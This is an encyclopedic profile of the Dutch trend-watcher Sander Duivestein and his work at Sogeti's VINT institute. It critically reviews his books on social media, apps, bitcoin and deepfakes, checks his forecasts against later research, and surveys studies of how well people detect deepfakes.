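# Sander Duivestein: Career, Books and Views of a Dutch Technology Trend-Watcher

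## Career, institute, co-authors and public speaking

Sander Duivestein (born 1971) is a Dutch author, keynote speaker and trend-watcher, who follows new technologies and habits and tells organisations what they may lead to. He has done this since at least 2009 for VINT, the research institute of Sogeti, an IT services company within the French group Capgemini. With colleagues he has written books and reports on social media, apps, big data, bitcoin, artificial intelligence (AI) and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered video, images or sound of people doing or saying things they never did). He speaks at Sogeti events, can be booked through a speakers' agency, and writes columns for the Dutch trade press.

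Most of what is in print about him comes from people with a reason to praise him. His employer's profile, SogetiLabs' *Sander Duivestein*, calls him "a highly acclaimed and top-rated trendwatcher" without saying who gave him that acclaim or rating. The agencies want customers to hire him. One small exception is *Machines met verbeeldingskracht* ("Machines with imagination"), a report on AI-made images, sound and video by Jarno Duursma, another Dutch trend-watcher (Duursma, 2019). Duursma thanked Duivestein and eight others for help such as thinking through ideas, reading drafts and editing. He thanked a separate group, which included people from the police, the public prosecutor and a deepfake-detection company, for help with the substance. The credit is modest, but it shows that someone outside Sogeti who worked on the same subject found Duivestein worth consulting.

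### Sogeti, SogetiLabs and VINT

Sogeti sells testing, cloud and cybersecurity services and operates in more than 100 locations, according to EtherCAT Technology Group's company entry, *Sogeti Nederland*. In 1994 it asked Michiel Boreel to set up a small research group. Boreel had trained as an industrial engineer and worked as a management consultant, systems programmer and account manager. Sogeti's *Speakers*, a set of biographies for the company's 2014 Executive Summit, gives the group's goal as "inspiring customers to apply new technology in business processes". The group's Dutch name, Verkenningsinstituut Nieuwe Technologie (VINT), means roughly "institute for exploring new technology". In English, the company expands VINT as Vision, Inspiration, Navigation and Trends.

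VINT wrote first for a Dutch audience and later for an international one, and many of its books were translated into English, French, German and Spanish. By 2009 it had offices in Amsterdam, Paris, Stockholm and Washington (Bloem, van Doorn and Duivestein, *Me the Media*, 2009). It is now part of SogetiLabs, a network of more than 150 Sogeti technology specialists (SogetiLabs, *About*). Most of them specialise in a particular technology, such as embedded software or cybersecurity, while VINT's staff look at where technology in general is heading and what organisations might do with it.

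VINT's method is informal. Sogeti acknowledges on its website that successful technologies, and still more their practical uses, are "hard, if not nearly impossible, to predict". VINT instead looks for human, social and technological patterns, applies common sense, and writes up its findings with many real examples for readers without a technical background. Sogeti is honest about these limits, but clients still have little to check in advance, because common sense has no measurable margin of error. To judge how good VINT's judgement is, they have to compare its old reports with what happened next.

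VINT publishes a study, usually on something managers have started to hear about, and sells it cheaply or gives it away. *Me the Media*, for example, has a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the book for non-commercial purposes, as long as they credit it and share the result on the same terms. A symposium, a dinner or both follow, and then workshops. Boreel runs the workshops inside client companies, where he and the client try to turn a new technology into a specific business opportunity. SogetiLabs advertises that it then builds such ideas with its clients.

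VINT's director, Menno van Doorn, won the 2007 award for Dutch IT researcher of the year from the trade magazine Computable. He told the magazine that, besides doing research, the institute explicitly aimed to hold workshops, symposia and *diners pensants* (dinners with a discussion). He thought this might be what set VINT apart from the other nominees.

At the 2014 summit, Van Doorn and Boreel shared the programme with an artist, a few business authors, and speakers from IBM, Microsoft, Nokia, Uber and Capgemini's own consulting arm. Several of those companies had their own technology to promote.

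Sogeti employs VINT's analysts and publishes their work, and its descriptions of the institute mention no outside funder. Sogeti writes that VINT's research can "kick-start corporate strategic debate", and a board that has been debating the cloud is a promising customer for a firm that sells cloud services. This gives everyone at VINT an incentive to find that a new technology matters a great deal and that clients should act soon. Duivestein's SogetiLabs profile ends with "It's adapt or die!", which expresses the same urgency.

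An incentive is a reason to check a claim, though, not proof that the claim is wrong. VINT's people have also said things that a sales department would have cut. Sogeti's own account of the institute includes the warning that not all technology creates value. Van Doorn told Computable that a researcher must not let a hype drive him mad, that the job is to separate sense from nonsense in time, and that complicated IT always loses to simpler IT. In 2013, Duivestein and his colleagues published *The Dark Side of Social Media*. Any bias probably affects how fast they expect change to come more than whether they mention risks.

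### Career

Neither Sogeti nor Duivestein's agencies mention his education. According to the author notes in *Me the Media*, he was previously an internet entrepreneur and a software architect at Capgemini, which is in the same group of companies as Sogeti. A software architect decides how the parts of a large program fit together, so he had some experience of how systems get built before he became a trend-watcher. His agencies still call him an internet entrepreneur, but neither they nor the notes name a business he founded.

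It is less clear when he made the switch. *Sander Duivestein*, by the agency The Next Speaker, dates his work as a researcher, author and speaker from 2005. That could be the year he joined VINT, the year he started blogging, or only an approximate date. The first firm date is 2009, when *Me the Media* listed him as a senior analyst at the institute. By June 2012 SogetiLabs was calling him a trend-watcher, and its profile gives him two titles, "Trend Watcher – New Media" and "Trend Analyst VINT".

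The same profile lists seven co-written books and reports between 2009 and 2014, on subjects from web media and cloud computing to bitcoin. The pace reflects the job, since a VINT analyst moves to a new technology roughly when the clients do. Reports on AI followed later in the decade. *Real Fake*, a book on synthetic media and deepfakes, came out in October 2021, and his agencies now promote him mainly for it.

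Sogeti has not always kept his biography up to date. Sogeti's *Executive Summit Malmö*, for a client event in Sweden, reprinted his old profile in full, including a publication list that stopped at 2014 and the forecast that "in 2020, everybody will be addicted to information". The event took place on 23 May in 2023 or later, since a colleague's biography beside the profile mentions a job he took on in 2023.

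### The co-authors

Van Doorn matters more to the work than any other colleague. He directs VINT and co-wrote both *Me the Media* and *Real Fake*. He studied economic psychology at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, and SogetiLabs' *Menno van Doorn* traces what it calls his human-centric view of technology to that training. The author notes in *Real Fake* (Pepping, van Doorn and Duivestein, 2021) describe a background in consumer psychology and advertising, and more interest in human behaviour than in technology. This partly explains why books from an IT company spend so much time on identity, trust and play, and comparatively little on how the software works.

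Jaap Bloem, a senior analyst at VINT when *Me the Media* appeared, had worked for publishing companies, KPMG Consulting and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes the open internet. Before joining the institute, Thijs Pepping specialised in humanistic counselling and education at the University of Humanistic Studies in Utrecht and worked with autistic children for five years, according to SogetiLabs' *Thijs Pepping*. He calls himself a humanistic trend analyst and co-wrote several VINT publications on AI and on what the institute called digital happiness. Thomas van Manen and Erik van Ommeren co-wrote some of the other reports.

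Outsiders mostly can't tell which co-author contributed what. *Me the Media* is a partial exception, because its author notes describe individual contributions. Bloem introduced "ITainment", the book's word for information technology as shared entertainment and learning. Van Doorn came up with the "media mass", the crowd of individual web users who were taking over from the mass media. The notes are vaguer about Duivestein, calling his knowledge of Web 2.0 (the generation of websites whose users supply the content) and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) "an important stimulus" in the making of the book. His interest in virtual worlds therefore predates *Real Fake*, a book with "the Metaverse" in its subtitle, by more than a decade.

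The author notes for *Real Fake* have no such division, so its claims belong to all three writers. Promotional texts are less careful about crediting all three. The Next Speaker, an agency, tells prospective customers that Duivestein "wrote the book" and names his two co-authors only further down. The agency also gives the October 2021 book a subtitle about "the era of ChatGPT", although OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. The subtitle of the 2021 English edition used "the Age of AI" instead. Somebody seems to have merged the original with its later update, which makes the writers look a year ahead of events.

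### On stage

Descriptions of his speaking style all come from the people who sell his talks, but they are specific enough to be useful. According to The Next Speaker, he shows many images in a short time, mixed with business cases, short clips, provocative statements and jokes, and adapts the material to the audience. The agency quotes one customer, Jack Neele of the asset manager Robeco, who liked the pictures, videos and anecdotes and summed up the message as "embrace the digital world". Agencies choose their testimonials, but Neele's account of the form matches the agency's, and his summary of the content is probably a fair report of what a business audience takes home.

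In June 2012, Duivestein gave a talk at a VINT symposium on big data, the analysis of very large and mixed collections of data. SogetiLabs' *VINT Symposium Recap* (2012) outlines his attempt to define the term. He started from the claim that measuring data is today's equivalent of the microscope, invented some four hundred years ago. Just as the microscope let people zoom in on things too small to see, data analysis lets an organisation zoom in on its own records to check what has already happened and watch what is happening now.

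The comparison is easy to remember and explains why more data can produce new kinds of knowledge, not just more of the old kind. But it leaves out the fact that a data set holds only what somebody chose or happened to record, whereas a lens shows whatever is under it. The symposium recap, a single web page, paired his talk with "Big Data Stories" by Dirk de Roos of the technology supplier IBM, and invited readers to download VINT's report and join the discussion on its blog.

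Speakers Academy's *Sander Duivestein* advertises his five regular talks. One is a version of *Real Fake*, and another, "The Frankenstein Factor", is about fear of AI. In the most general, "Reboot: The Future Is Now", he argues roughly that smartphones and tablets pushed society from linear into exponential change, and that AI, 3D printing, blockchain and other technologies are on the same curve and strengthen one another. He says companies can't keep up because each tries to preserve the problem it was once the solution to, so they must adopt new technology or disappear.

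"In Code We Trust" is more interesting. It contrasts the scandals at Volkswagen, FIFA and the Catholic Church with people's willingness to get into a stranger's car because of a high Uber score, or to let an unknown guest sleep in their house because Airbnb vouches for them. Duivestein concludes that trust is moving from centrally run organisations to decentralised networks. The observation about strangers holds up well enough, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Uber and Airbnb are also centrally run and each owns the ratings its users rely on. Bitcoin, which he also mentions, is a much better example, since it lets people pay each other without a bank or platform in between.

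The last of the five, "The Synthetic Generation", is based on the idea that the years between ten and twenty-five shape a generation. On this view, children who spend those years online and offline at once will find the phrase "digital transformation" meaningless, and some of them affect business as influencers before they have a career. The description opens by claiming that sociologists agree about the formative years, but it doesn't name any of them.

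In *Sander Duivestein*, another agency, Sprekershuys, offers four of these talks in English, with the same wording apart from the translation. Presumably both agencies work from a text that he or Sogeti supplied, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Most of his traceable appearances were in the Netherlands. The Malmö summit is the clearest one abroad, although Sogeti listed him there only as an expert to meet, without a talk title. Sprekershuys also links to an English-language episode, "Really Fake and Synthetic Media with Sander Duivestein" (number 275 in its series), and to a video about VINT's 2022 symposium, themed "Metamorphosis".

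### Columns and television

His written journalism is easier to confirm than his broadcasting. He writes a regular column, "De Metagids" ("The Meta Guide"), for Marketingfacts, a Dutch website about marketing. *De Metagids #93*, dated 30 January 2024, is about the romance of piracy as a media strategy (Duivestein, 2024). The article index Journa lists the column and also connects him with the magazines CIO and Emerce, the Belgian business newspaper De Tijd and the communication blog Frankwatching.

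Other claims come only from the agency Sprekershuys, which writes that he publishes in the national newspaper Trouw, that he is the most widely read blogger on Frankwatching, and that "last year" he was a guest on the late-night talk show *Pauw en Witteman* and the current-affairs programmes *Brandpunt* and *Nieuwsuur*. The biography is undated, but *Pauw en Witteman* went off the air in 2014, so it was written in 2015 at the latest. The talk descriptions below it mention the yellow-vest protests of late 2018, so the page combines text from different years, and the best-known names are in the oldest part.

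The television appearances are plausible, since the agency is unlikely to have invented appearances on three well-known programmes, but it doesn't report what he talked about on them. The Frankwatching claim has no reader count to support it. It may well have been true around 2014, when he was publishing one or two reports a year on topics that the Dutch business press was about to take up.

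## Books and reports on social media, apps and digital disruption

The earliest title on Duivestein's list is *Me the Media*, which he wrote with Jaap Bloem and Menno van Doorn. The Dutch edition presumably came out in 2008 and the English one a year later. The English edition's imprint page is dated 2009 and lists a translator, and in *Echt nep*, the Dutch original of *Real Fake*, van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping (2021) recall publishing *Me the Media* and holding a symposium about it in 2008.

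### *Me the Media*

Bloem and colleagues divide the history of media into three revolutions: print, then radio and television, then the web. Before the web, they argue, a small elite of companies, politicians and journalists did the talking while everybody else "listened, watched, slept and consumed". In their account, YouTube, blogs and social networks let anyone publish, and the "media mass" took over. They predict that business will become a "conversation economy", in which customers talk back, and that the whole of society will then change in the same way. Their main political example is Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, which organised supporters through its own website, YouTube and Facebook.

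Even then, they worried that people might spend so much time chatting and twittering for fun that nobody would produce anything significant, and they expected most bloggers to get a few seconds of fame at best. But they had no doubt that the elites' monopoly was "gone for good".

By its authors' account, Dutch colleges and universities used the book in their courses, and it was runner-up for marketing book of the year. Silicon Republic's *Can traditional media survive the third media revolution?* called it "beautifully illustrated" and included an interview with Van Doorn. The authors were ahead of their audience. Only three of the several hundred people at the 2008 symposium raised a hand when they asked who was on Twitter.

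The prediction was half right. Far more people did get a public voice, and uploads to YouTube grew from 10 hours of video every minute in 2008 to 500 hours by about 2020. But power did not spread in the same way. A few companies now own the platforms and decide what each user sees on them. Van Doorn and colleagues admit that they had expected a level playing field. By their figures, Facebook's estimated value rose from $15 billion to $752 billion, and YouTube's from $2 billion to $300 billion.

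### The cloud, the crisis and the iPhone

SogetiLabs credits Duivestein as co-author of two books. *Collaboration in the Cloud* (2009), which his profile lists as "with the Cloud", is about working together through online software. *Don't Be Evil* (2010) treats the economic crisis as part of a larger shift from one set of dominant technologies and business habits to another.

*The App Effect* has a fourth author, Andreas Sjöström. *Echt nep* dates it to 2010, which must be a mistake, because *The App Effect* cites research from August 2011. Computable gives 23 January 2012 as the publication date of the Dutch edition, and the imprints of both the Dutch and English editions give 2012.

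*The App Effect* (Bloem, van Doorn and colleagues, 2012) grew out of hundreds of conversations with Sogeti customers who wanted their own apps. It argues that apps matter less than the change in behaviour they cause. People who always have the internet at hand expect instant answers, bring their own devices to work, and complain in public when a company lets them down. The book lists ten such effects, including addiction and information overload, and advises companies to become a "Social Business" that is open about what it does and lets customers and employees help run it. Its harsher advice is to "get rid of dawdlers" and remove managers who barely know Facebook or Twitter.

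### Big data and connected things

Duivestein co-wrote *No More Secrets with Big Data Analytics* (2013) with Van Doorn, Bloem, Thomas van Manen, Erik van Ommeren and Sandeep Sachdeva. It is a practical introduction to what organisations can learn from large data sets, with guidance on social data and privacy. Sogeti promised readers "an independent viewpoint", although the company itself sold data services.

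Next came four reports on the internet of things, meaning objects and machines with sensors and a network connection. The first, written by the same group without Sachdeva, appeared on 12 November 2013. According to Sogeti's *IT in everything* (2013), its central claim was that connected objects would drastically cut waste of time, energy, money and machinery. Sogeti also repeated a forecast, which it credited to "many futurologists", of 50 billion connected objects by 2020. Most industry counts for 2020 came to less than half that number, even with phones and computers included. Estimates of the economic effect ran from $2,700 billion to $14,400 billion. VINT took these to mean that the whole economy was involved, but such a wide range also suggests that nobody knew how large the effect would be.

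*Empathic Things*, about technology in, on and around the body, followed early in 2014. The third report, in June, was about connecting the systems that control factory machinery to office IT. According to Sogeti's *Internet of Things Inspires a Marriage Between OT and IT* (2014), the practical obstacle was that engineers and IT staff speak different languages, and the authors wanted a new course of education to fix this. By then, David Excoffier and René Maas had replaced Bloem and Van Manen. Sogeti names Duivestein as an author of the first and third reports. The evidence that he co-wrote *Empathic Things* and the last report, *Smart Cities*, is weaker, since Sogeti said only that he was working on them.

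### Bitcoin as a platform

The 2014 report *It's not the currency, it's the platform, stupid!* argues that the platform behind bitcoin matters more than the currency. Bitcoin depends on a blockchain, a shared record of ownership maintained by many computers. If such a record can handle payments, it could in principle also handle property deeds, shares and contracts, and currency would be only its first use. Duivestein's SogetiLabs author page also lists the sequel, *Blockchain: cryptoplatform for a frictionless economy*.

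The claim has proved mostly backwards for bitcoin itself. People overwhelmingly hold it as an investment, and comparatively little else runs on it. The claim holds up better for blockchains in general. Ethereum, launched in 2015, was designed to run programs as well as record payments, and developers have built a great deal on it. Yet one of the biggest uses of these newer platforms is stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, so money remains central there too. Companies' blockchain projects have often struggled. For example, Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, their blockchain for shipping documents, in 2023 because too few others in the industry would commit to it.

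### "Digital Darwinism"

In the middle of the decade VINT gathered its general argument into a series, *Design to Disrupt*. Duivestein wrote the second report, *New Digital Competition*, with Bloem, van Doorn and two others. The series started from the idea that new technology and new competitors together were speeding up innovation. Duivestein's profile calls the result "Digital Darwinism". The underlying idea, as in his "Reboot" talk, is that technologies strengthen one another.

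Bloem and colleagues point out that handheld computers, mobile phones, satellite navigation and touch controls had all existed for years before Apple combined them in the iPhone. Within four years, Apple, which had never made a phone before, was taking half the mobile industry's profits. Other firms then built on the combination. WhatsApp could undercut text messaging because people already carried a small computer with an internet connection. Companies that watch only their usual rivals may miss this kind of threat, as phone companies did when they lost income to WhatsApp.

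The same reasoning explains why an idea can fail at first and succeed later. Van Doorn argued in 2013 that the internet of things had better prospects than during its first hype in 1999, because social media, mobile devices, data analysis and cloud computing had since spread. A manager can check whether the supporting technologies exist yet, which makes this argument more useful than a general claim that everything is accelerating.

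"Adapt or die" itself is harder to check, because people can always say afterwards that a firm that failed didn't adapt and that one that survived did. Early adoption doesn't guarantee success either. *The App Effect* presented the Telegraaf Media Group as an inspiration, partly because it owned the Dutch social network Hyves, but the group shut Hyves down as a social network in 2013. Firms that rushed into an idea too early also tend to be forgotten, while Kodak's failure to adapt is widely remembered.

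The foreword to *Het App-effect*, the Dutch edition of the book (Bloem, van Doorn and colleagues, 2012), came from an advisory board with executives from Rabobank, Vodafone and Achmea as well as Sogeti and Capgemini. The board warmly recommended the book but called the choice between Social Business and "Out-Of-Business" a rather bold position to take.

### The 2020 addiction forecast

Sogeti presented the findings behind *The App Effect* at its client summit in Lisbon on 6 October 2011 (Sogeti, 2011). The headline was that everyone would be addicted to information by 2020.

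For the six-month study, VINT worked with Sogeti's app specialists, two outside futures research firms, and experts such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Kia Nobre. They combined the results in a scenario workshop lasting several days. Sogeti (2011) wrote that VINT's "qualitative research shows" that something will happen to everybody by a given year. Scenarios can't establish this, though they help organisations prepare for things that might happen.

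The announcement backed this up with survey figures. According to the research company Nielsen, 57% of iPad users took the device to bed, and 58% of smartphone users consulted their phone while visiting family or friends. The announcement also cited *The World Unplugged*, an international study in which about 1,000 students tried to go 24 hours without their mobile devices and most failed. Sogeti compared their cravings to those of heroin addicts. But according to the book, the test was much harder because the students also had to give up email, music, news and television, so failing it doesn't show that somebody is addicted to a phone.

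The book added a British figure, that 75% of adult smartphone users had a "severe or moderate addiction". It came from the communications regulator Ofcom, which asked people to rate their own addiction from 1 to 10, as Microsoft's *UK adults now prefer to text than phone according to Ofcom report* (2012) explains. In 2011, 37% gave themselves a high score. Only 27% of British adults had a smartphone at the time, according to The Next Web's *Increasing number of Britons “highly addicted” to smartphones as usage booms* (2011). VINT's 75% was therefore about a fifth of all British adults, and the 37% with high scores about a tenth.

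*Prevalence of problematic smartphone usage and associated mental health outcomes* (Sohn, Rees and colleagues, 2019) provided a better test of the forecast just before its deadline. It combined 41 studies of 41,871 children and young people, and counted smartphone use as problematic if it came with some dysfunction, such as anxiety when the phone was out of reach or neglect of other activities. The median prevalence was 23.3%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 14% to 31%. A later worldwide analysis, cited in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Internet, Smartphone, and Gaming Addictions* (2026), put smartphone addiction at 27%. On this evidence, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin, even for young people.

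These percentages are not very reliable. The 41 studies that Sohn and colleagues combined used 24 questionnaires. Some counted a single symptom, such as distress without the phone, while others also looked for loss of control, neglect of other activities and evidence of harm. Sohn and colleagues rated 22 of the studies as poor and none as better than moderate. Thirty of the studies came from Asia. They left one study, which reported a rate of 71.9%, out of their calculation on stress.

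Researchers also disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but not smartphone addiction. *If I can get my work done, I'm not addicted* (2026) summarises an argument by Panova and Carbonell that heavy phone use often lacks the severe physical dependence and relapse of drug addiction, so "problematic use" may be a better term. Anderson and Wood found in 2025 that Instagram users tend to overestimate how addicted they are, and according to Nature Asia (2025), they suggested that news coverage may contribute to this. If phone users do the same, Ofcom's self-ratings were probably too high.

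VINT used the word "addicted" far more loosely. In October 2011 it said people would be addicted to information, but by the book's launch, in Sogeti's *Social is the new capital*, it was apps. Van Doorn explained that in 2020 every individual would use apps, consciously or not, as an extension of the senses. If that is all "addicted" means, the forecast came close to true in a country like the Netherlands, though not worldwide, since around three billion people were still offline. But then the forecast is only that people would rely on their phones all day, which was a good call in 2011 but much less alarming than the headline.

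### From addiction to well-being

*The App Effect* was fairly cheerful about addiction. Its chapter on addiction opens with the difficulty of getting anyone to use yet another app, then offers "the good news" that the whole world is getting hooked on mobile devices. It then explains the work of B.J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher who studied how technology changes behaviour. Fogg argued that people act when they are motivated, the action is easy, and something triggers it at the right moment. A phone can supply the trigger and a "buy" button together, whereas a billboard for pasta has no button. The chapter also covers Fogg's eight steps for designing such products, and only at the end raises the possibility that all this might leave people "blunted and antisocial".

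Soon afterwards, *The Dark Side of Social Media* (2013) shifted the emphasis to the harmful side effects of social media, often in combination with the phone. Four later reports, titled *Digital Happiness*, were about how technology could serve human well-being. The best evidence that Duivestein co-authored these four is that Van Doorn and colleagues write that "we" wrote them. However, this "we" may not include everyone in the group, since they also use it for *Me the Media*, which Pepping did not write.

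In 2021, the three recalled *The App Effect* as a book about the addictive pull of endless timelines and red notification dots, which makes it sound more like a warning than it was. By then they held that decisions about technology had become ethical decisions, and that people can steer technology rather than just let it happen to them. This is hard to reconcile with Digital Darwinism, in which the technology arrives regardless and a company can choose only how quickly to adapt.

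## Real Fake: the argument about deepfakes and synthetic media

In *Real Fake*, Duivestein and his co-authors develop the idea that people can steer technology. They called the book a sequel to both *Me the Media* and *Digital Happiness*. Its subject is synthetic media, meaning images, sound, text, video and virtual experiences made or altered with AI. They class deepfakes as "heavy" synthetic media, along with virtual worlds and computer-generated people. The "light" kind includes the filter that smooths wrinkles in a Zoom call and software that removes the sound of a colleague eating crisps.

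### Origin, editions and reception

The book took two years. It began at a meeting in Oxford with a team that Luciano Floridi had put together, as Van Doorn wrote in *NEW BOOK ALERT* (2021). In August 2021, when Pepping announced the full title in the VINT newsletter *ISSUE #24* (2021), the subtitle mentioned only artificial intelligence. By the book's release on 15 October, which Pepping reported in *ISSUE #36* (2021), the subtitle also mentioned deepfakes and the metaverse. Facebook renamed itself Meta two weeks later, and Van Doorn called the book well timed, "to say the least".

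The English edition has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share it for non-commercial purposes but forbids sharing altered versions. The licence for *Me the Media* had allowed altered versions, and the restriction is odd for a book that celebrates everyone's new power to remake media.

Most of the published praise came from people involved in the launch. George Colony, head of the research firm Forrester and one of the first readers, wrote that the book "educates, terrifies, and stimulates simultaneously". Andrew Keen, who wrote the introduction, called it the right work at the right time. Keen had attacked amateur web content in *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), which made him an unlikely ally for people who had welcomed the "media mass". Ordinary readers were a little less enthusiastic. The Dutch edition by van Doorn and colleagues had an average rating of 3.73, presumably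 out of five, on a reading list that the Internet Society republished in 2022.

In the 2024 update, the three write that they never expected the book to be a bestseller, and that the Dutch bookseller Managementboek gave it "Evergreen" status. They attribute this to the release of ChatGPT, which brought their subject to a wide audience.

### Four questions for Google

The 2021 edition has four parts, each answering a question framed as a Google search. The first question is whether the difference between real and fake is disappearing. Pepping and colleagues answer that it isn't, but that new shades are appearing between the two.

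*Real Fake* bases its argument on human nature. It draws on the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, who argued in *Homo Ludens* ("man the player", 1938) that play is older than culture and helped to form it. It also draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's picture of daily life as a stage performance, and on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that people cooperate in large numbers because they believe in shared fictions, such as money and nations. It uses the name "Homo Syntheticus" for the same player equipped with AI, who tells stories, plays games, and can now remake faces, voices and whole surroundings on a screen.

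They also divide up the reality that this player plays with. Objective reality exists whether or not anybody is looking, subjective reality is what goes on in one person's head, and collective imaginary reality consists of the beliefs and fantasies that a group shares. They add synthetic reality, which they count as objective because a document in Microsoft Teams, like a bridge, is still there after everyone has forgotten it.

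This is true of the file, but it doesn't settle whether the events it shows took place. In their talks, the authors show fake photos of Ronald Reagan handing America over to the Russians. Those photos exist as objectively as any others, but the handover never happened. People worry about deepfakes because they can show events that never took place.

The book's opening example is a photograph of General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback at his headquarters in City Point, Virginia, during the American Civil War. Levin Corbin Handy published it in 1902, after joining three pictures from around 1864. He took Grant's head from one, the horse and the rider's body from another, and the background from a third. The moment it shows never happened, but Grant did have his headquarters at City Point, so "fake" is too crude a word for the picture. Real Fake presents it as one of the shades between real and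 fake, and as evidence that people wanted to play with reality long before they had AI.

They also wrongly call it the first photo known for certain to have been edited. In 1857, for example, Oscar Rejlander exhibited a picture made from about thirty negatives. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument, because the habit is even older than they say.

A more serious problem is that the example hides what has changed. Researchers at the Library of Congress could expose Handy's picture because the three originals survived. The 2024 edition prints it beside the AI-made image of the pope in a white puffer jacket, which has no original to find. The authors aren't consistent about how much is new. In his newsletters, Pepping calls playing with reality an "ancient game", but Studium Generale Eindhoven, a university lecture programme, advertised a talk in which he would argue that humanity is about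 to enter a completely new chapter with new rules.

*Real Fake* next asks why facts so often lose to fiction. A filter bubble is the narrow selection of material that an algorithm shows someone. A "reality bubble" also includes the person's intuitions, prejudices and friends, and conversation between people in different bubbles seems doomed to fail. The main example is "conspirituality", a mixture of conspiracy theories and New Age belief that spread during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Real Fake* follows the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, and so doesn't conclude that the brain is defective. According to Mercier, people reasoning alone mostly find reasons for what they already think, and they need others to find the flaws. If he is right, reality bubbles are a problem because nobody inside them challenges those reasons.

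*Real Fake* adds synthetic media as a fourth revolution to the three described in *Me the Media*. It argues that the earlier revolutions spread knowledge, while this one spreads the power to create, because anyone with a phone can do what used to take a film studio. Synthetic media also save companies money. The Russian phone company MegaFon put Bruce Willis's face on a local actor for a series of commercials, and Willis, who didn't have to travel, probably received one or two million dollars.

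*Real Fake* came out a year before ChatGPT, when making pictures with AI was still mostly a specialist's hobby, and it correctly predicted that ordinary people would soon make convincing images, voices and video by asking for them. Its forecast was weaker on who would own the tools. A handful of companies supply the best image and video generators, so control is concentrated again, as it was with social media.

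The last question in *Real Fake* is how to restore the relationship with reality, and the answer has two parts. The first, "reality ethics", means clear rules and responsibilities for playing with reality, with human happiness and well-being as the standard. The second, "restoration stories", comes from the British journalist George Monbiot, who argues that successful political movements tell people how powerful forces brought disorder to the land and how heroes will put it right. *Real Fake* calls for synthetic media to tell hopeful stories of this kind. One of its examples is *Traveling While Black*, a virtual-reality film that lets viewers experience something of what black Americans faced on the road.

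Well-being is a slippery standard for judging fakes, though, as one of VINT's own examples shows. After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, a former Greek fire commander made an AI picture of a rescuer holding a small child. He labelled it as fake, but it spread as a real photo, although the rescuer had six fingers. Many people who learned the truth didn't mind, because the picture had moved them. If happiness is the test, it arguably passes. Yet the article that discusses it, by van Doorn (2023), in *ISSUE #98*, treats it as pollution of the information that everyone depends on. (A closing line suggests that somebody else, presumably Duivestein, wrote the article with him.)

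The same article opens with the aim of preventing fake from becoming "the new real", and Duivestein's talk on the subject is titled *Nep is het nieuwe echt* ("Fake is the new real"). As Speakers Academy describes it, the talk is milder than its title. It covers the cartoon band Gorillaz, the computer-generated influencer Lil Miquela, and Sweetie, a digital child that the charity Terre des Hommes used to identify men who tried to pay for online child abuse. Sweetie is probably his best example of a useful fake. He has also tried the technology himself. *ISSUE #83* (Duivestein, 2022) shows his own hologram, from an event where he had just presented the book.

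### What changed in 2024

For the update, the authors put their four questions to ChatGPT instead of Google. They add that humans wrote the whole book, and call it a sign of the times that they have to mention this. The 2021 text had discussed GPT-3 and generative adversarial networks, an older technique in which one program makes fakes and another tries to detect them. By 2024, the term "generative AI" covered both.

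The new introduction opens with the photo that the Princess of Wales released in March 2024 to calm rumours about her health. Internet sleuths counted at least eighteen oddities, news agencies withdrew the picture, and the princess admitted to having edited it. She then announced in a genuine video that she had cancer, and people doubted that too. This is a better example than Grant of the world the book describes, because a small, clumsy edit was enough to make people distrust a true announcement.

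They now expected "deepfake perfection", the point at which nobody can tell fake from real, and admitted that the picture of the pope's jacket had been the first to fool everyone. A fake photo of the singer Katy Perry at the Met Gala fooled her mother. They added voice-cloning fraud and a fake Joe Biden telling New Hampshire voters to stay at home, and wrote at length about populism, which they saw as a threat to independent media and the courts.

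They also introduced the liar's dividend, the advantage a liar gets from the mere existence of deepfakes, because he can dismiss real evidence as fake. Their example is Donald Trump, who replied "Maybe it's AI" when reporters asked about red marks that cameras had caught on his hand.

The Dutch text of 2024 still promises synthetic media a "golden future", in the same words as in 2021, but one sentence is more careful. The English edition of 2021 says "Humans are generally skilled in distinguishing between fake and real", while the 2024 text says only that people are not naive about it. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, though part of the difference may be due to translation.

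### Can people tell?

Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants in the meta-analysis *As good as chance*. People spotted about 55% of deepfakes, which was not clearly better than chance because the margin of error included 50%. The later version, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, covers the same papers. Fake faces are particularly hard to detect. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of realistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance.

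Some newer experiments give more support to *Real Fake*. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people beat chance on both faces and voices, but those who were good at detecting fake voices weren't necessarily good at detecting fake faces. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people made 780 judgements about videos and got 76% right. They recognised 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. But they were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so they couldn't use their confidence to tell when they were about to make a mistake.

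Video seems to give people more clues than a still picture does. In *Is this real?*, people scored at chance on images, worse than software, but beat the software on video. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, also found that people did much better than AI detectors on the sort of footage an amateur might shoot. People and software made different mistakes, so combining their judgments worked best. Overall, people seem poor at still images and moderately good at some videos, so "generally skilled" is still too strong.

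Duivestein and his co-authors also predicted that people would learn to understand the new shades over time. Brief training or feedback produces only modest gains, according to the summary of Diel's work in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026). *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2% accuracy in experiments designed to improve it, and advises caution about the practical value of that result. Hardly anyone has tested the prediction properly, because it concerned learning over years and most experiments record a first reaction, as *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) points out. The fakes also improve over those years. At a University of Groningen event in June 2026, the researcher George Azzopardi called detection a game of cat and mouse.

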